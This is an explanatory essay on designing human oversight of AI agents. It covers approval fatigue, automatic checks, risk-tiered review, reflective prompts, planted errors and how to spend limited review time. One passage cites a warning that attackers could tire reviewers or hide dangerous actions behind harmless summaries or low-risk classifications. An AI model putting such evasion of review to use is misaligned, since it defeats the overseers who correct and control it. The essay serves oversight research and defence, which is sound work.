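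For the dispatcher, the equivalent would be a map showing closed roads alongside the proposed route, which would probably help her more than a paragraph about how the program weighed drive times. The Army aviators read about why the automation had taken over a task, which did little to help them with the tasks they still had. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

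### Sending people less to check

A program could compare each route with the city's list of closures before the dispatcher sees the plan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automatic checks like this for anything that doesn't require judgement. Such checks can work very well, as when Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that paid testers mostly approved. But a check covers only what its designers thought of, so the billing code that ignored refunds could pass.

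An agent can also finish a related set of actions and present them together for review. A request to delete a folder looks alarming on its own, but harmless when the reviewer can see that the agent first copied the folder elsewhere. Batching should reduce interruptions, but there is little evidence on whether it helps people catch errors. People are more likely to skim a large batch, and their review comes too late if the agent has already permanently deleted something. Batching would also be a poor fit for dispatchers, because patients can't wait for a batch to fill up.

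*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests reserving human review for actions that are irreversible, unusual or far-reaching, and for those where confidence is low. An automatic policy would handle the rest. Each reviewer would also have a maximum load, and if requests exceeded it, the system would have to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without a limit, a reviewer with too many requests can keep up only by checking each one less carefully.

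*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several sources now favour matching oversight to the stakes, because approving every action is already proving hard to sustain. It also cites a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers could tire reviewers on purpose or hide a dangerous action behind a harmless-looking summary. Sending reviewers fewer requests makes it harder to tire them, but it could make it easier to hide a dangerous action, since an attacker who gets an action classed as low-risk avoids human review altogether.

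### Making people think first

If the dispatcher chooses an ambulance before she sees the program's plan, she can't anchor on that plan. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. People given these designs followed wrong recommendations less often than people given only a recommendation and an explanation, but they disliked the most effective designs.

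When people make their own plan first, planning assistance saves them less effort. In the workload sum, forming a plan took the programmer 16 effort-minutes. If she did this before reading the agent's plan and nothing else changed, delegating the routine feature would take 37 effort-minutes instead of 21, still less than the 46 for building it herself. Delegating the feature with unwritten rules would take 74 instead of 58. Her own plan would probably make checking and repair easier, though, and a five-minute sketch may be enough to remind her of a rule she forgot to write down.

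Another option is a tool that flags problems in the dispatcher's plan but never proposes one. She assigns ambulance 7 herself, and the program warns her that the bridge on its route has closed. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested this idea in 1999 with hospital laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood samples. Staff made fewer mistakes when a program flagged steps that looked wrong. The flight assistant LISA, which warned pilots of dangers unprompted, worked similarly.

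A critic leaves the planning to the dispatcher, so it suits a service that wants fewer mistakes more than one that wants to handle more calls. It can also encourage automation bias if she comes to assume her plan is sound whenever the critic raises no objection, even when the city's list is out of date.

Prompts that require people to analyse a plan are a less demanding way to make them think more about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts with 214 online participants, who reviewed five AI-written plans for tasks such as summarising a news article, along with the drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. After a first look, 45 participants had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another 50 had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen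 if it failed or changed. A third group of 59 answered both questions, and the remaining 60 got no prompt.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who answered the what-if question accepted the most (p = .008). Neither group differed significantly from people without a prompt. The main comparison therefore shows that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, but not that either worked better than no prompt.

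A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. In it, people given the assumptions question had less than half the odds of a correct judgement that people without a prompt had (odds ratio 0.45, p = .002). But in the same analysis participants also judged the faulty plans more accurately than the sound ones, which is the opposite of what the unadjusted figures show. This mismatch may mean that right and wrong answers were coded the wrong way round. If so, the assumptions question helped; if not, it did harm.

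Average workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .39). This is encouraging, but the ratings covered the whole task, and most tasks involved a source text of several hundred words as well as a draft, so one extra question might barely affect them. People rated the assumptions question as less demanding than the pair of questions. They found the pair most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce the number of faulty plans they accepted.

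The dispatcher's example suggests why a question about assumptions might work better. If she asks what the route depends on, one answer is that the bridge is open, which she can check. Asking what would happen if ambulance 7 arrived late may lead her to think carefully about the patient but never about the bridge. In interviews with 12 other people, Ghosh and colleagues found that both prompts led participants to return to plan steps and source material they had skipped.

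### Changing the workload during a shift

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does in response to conditions such as poor performance or high workload, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A dispatch program might assign ambulances itself during a rush and hand the job back to human dispatchers when calls slow down. In theory, this prevents both overload and underload.

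A 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy supports temporarily handing automated work back to people. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine instruments. They detected few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the instrument task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, this group caught significantly more of its failures than participants who had never done the task by hand.

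How tasks are handed over also matters. Vogl and colleagues compared changes that aviators agreed to with changes that the system forced on them. When the changes were voluntary, aviators understood the situation much better (η² = .58), relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less time watching tasks it was handling. Asking first takes a little attention, but it lets the person know that the change is coming.

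A system that adapts to the overseer's state also has to estimate that state correctly. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022) proposed adjusting automation before anything goes wrong, based on how well a person is likely to take over. But the group's experiments gave conflicting results on whether high workload predicts poor recovery, so it isn't clear what such a system should measure.

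*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) suggests estimating a crew's workload from its surroundings. On a submarine, a torpedo in the water or more than 15 nearby vessels would indicate a busy crew, and the system would then hold back minor cybersecurity alerts. An intrusion can do the most damage when the crew is busy, so the system estimates the danger of an attack separately and shows more alerts when that danger rises. It also saves hidden alerts for later audit and sends the crew some alerts for review regardless. The proposal has no test data yet.

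Rotation and practice can follow a fixed schedule, so they don't require an estimate of anyone's state. A half-hour break restored detection in Mackworth's clock test, and people who planned flights only with automation lost the most skill. A service could have each dispatcher assign ambulances by hand for one shift a month. With rotation, the person who takes over knows less about what has happened that night, so the service would need to overlap shifts, as Bainbridge's plant operators did.

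### Planted errors

Airport security uses planted errors on a large scale. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The software then notifies the screener that the weapon wasn't real, whether she reported it or missed it. The airport learns how often she detects a threat, and she gets feedback that her ordinary work rarely provides.

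Planted errors may also improve detection by making faults less rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the dispatch program makes an error in one plan in 500 and the service plants an error in one plan in 50, the dispatcher will see 22 faulty plans in every 1,000 instead of two. She has more reason to keep looking, as long as she can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

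Correcting planted errors adds to the dispatcher's work without helping any patient, and someone must catch the ones she misses. The measurement is also slow, since the service would have only 20 planted errors to judge her by after 1,000 plans.

People can also score well on planted errors and still miss problems that don't resemble them. In 2015, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, while projected images test only how well someone reads an X-ray. If a dispatch service's planted errors all involve closed bridges, the service will learn little about whether its staff would notice that a hospital has stopped taking patients.

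Planted errors are a form of surveillance, as are records of how long a person reviews each plan or how often she disagrees. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could judge overseers' performance with data collected to support them. These measures also become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their scores. A dispatcher whose bonus depends on review time can leave each plan open while she does something else, and one whose bonus depends on catching planted errors can stop every plan that looks slightly odd.

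Counting false alarms would expose the second trick. Keeping the results out of decisions about pay and promotion would also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Dispatchers have less reason to game a test if those are the only consequences.

### Which remedies have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list 23 measures, in six groups, for supporting people who oversee AI agents. The table shows the best evidence for each group, much of it from experiments described earlier.

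| Group | Measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Deciding first; choosing whether to see the AI's answer; questions about reasoning; approval before consequential steps | The first two reduced overreliance on single recommendations. Questions about plans had unclear benefits. Testers approved most dangerous commands. |
| Design of decisions | Limits on what the agent does alone; batches; automatic checks; supportive displays | An automatic check beat testers on dangerous commands. Displays had mixed results. Evidence on limits comes from simulation, and evidence on batches is lacking. |
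| Monitoring | Review times; rates of disagreement; requests for evidence; planted errors; changes in the agent's style; audits | Planted errors measure detection well. Whether any of these improves oversight of agents is unknown. |
| Training | Practice without AI; learning to evaluate output; learning to notice one's own fatigue | People who only used automation lost planning skill. Programmers found more defects after feedback. Evidence on noticing fatigue is lacking. |
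| Scheduling | Breaks; rotation; sharing long tasks | Breaks restored detection in a watching task. Rotation and sharing lack tests with agents. |
| Roles | Expertise; separation from people who benefit from approval; incentives | Advanced programmers fixed far more defects than beginners. The other two lack tests with agents. |

Two of the monitoring measures are new proposals. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as the reviewer tires. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, which seems sensible but makes it harder to tell which ones work.

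### What a better interface could not fix

The evidence on roles and motivation is thin, partly because short experiments can't show how a job feels after two months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and comment on what the assistant should have done differently.

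The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom, but they found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether it changed anything. In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors
- comments on the tutors' own feedback
- messages to students
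- a one-time revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback

The filter made the work more interesting, and sharing cases gave the tutors a sense of community. They still doubted that their reviews mattered. The assistant had changed only once, because the lecturer wanted to be sure of the feedback's quality before using it. One tutor complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", rather than that it took time. Reducing the workload further would not have solved this.

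The tutors also had no agreed standard for what counted as an error. One realised they had judged a behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and its opposite to be a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show such disagreements and help people discuss them, but someone with authority has to decide what the assistant should do. A dispatch service has the same problem if nobody has said how much delay is acceptable to avoid a risky road. Its dispatchers will disagree about which plans are faulty, and planted errors can't be used to measure how well they detect faults without an agreed right answer.

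The study had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks, and it didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. It therefore can't show that discouraged tutors were worse overseers, though people who think their reviews go unread have little reason to be thorough.

### How to spend one hour of review

Suppose a programmer has one hour a day to review what her agents do. She could divide it equally among all their actions or spend it on the few that look risky.

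*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a similar choice with 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately difficult to classify. A language model helped score their risk, and a simulated reviewer checked every action above a chosen score. The reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. A reviewer that tires this quickly is bound to do better with fewer reviews, so the simulation illustrates the argument but does not test it on people.

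The programmer might do better to concentrate even if she never tired. Say her agents take 240 actions a day, and an automatic sorter flags 24 of them as risky. An equal share of the hour gives her 15 seconds per action. If she reviews only the flagged ones, she has 150 seconds for each. Assume that the chance of catching a harmful action rises with the review time t, in seconds, as

h(t) = 1 − e^(−t/60).

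In a hypothetical example, a reviewer catches 22% of harmful actions when she spends 15 seconds on each action and 92% when she spends 150 seconds. But if she spends her time only on the actions a sorter flags, she can't catch the harmful ones it misses.

| Share of harmful actions that the sorter flags | Caught if she spreads the hour | Caught if she concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 22% | 9% |
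| 24% | 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 22% | 46% |
| 80% | 22% | 73% |
| 95% | 22% | 87% |

The sorter only has to flag about a quarter of the harmful actions for her to do at least as well by concentrating on the flagged ones. Harmful actions are also more common among the actions she then reviews. If one action in 200 is harmful and the sorter flags 80% of the harmful ones, one in 25 flagged actions is harmful, which should help her stay alert.

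Concentrating helps most when an error takes a minute or two of thought to find. If harmful actions are instead so obvious that the 60 in the formula becomes 10, she catches 80% by concentrating with the same sorter and 78% by spreading the hour.

It also leaves her with no idea what the sorter misses. She could spend 50 minutes on the flagged actions and the other ten checking ten randomly chosen unflagged actions, for a minute each. Her overall catch rate would drop only from 73% to 71%. But harmful actions are so rare among the unflagged ones that she would find one only about every 140 days. She would learn about the sorter much faster by giving it a few hundred actions she already knows are harmful and counting how many it flags.
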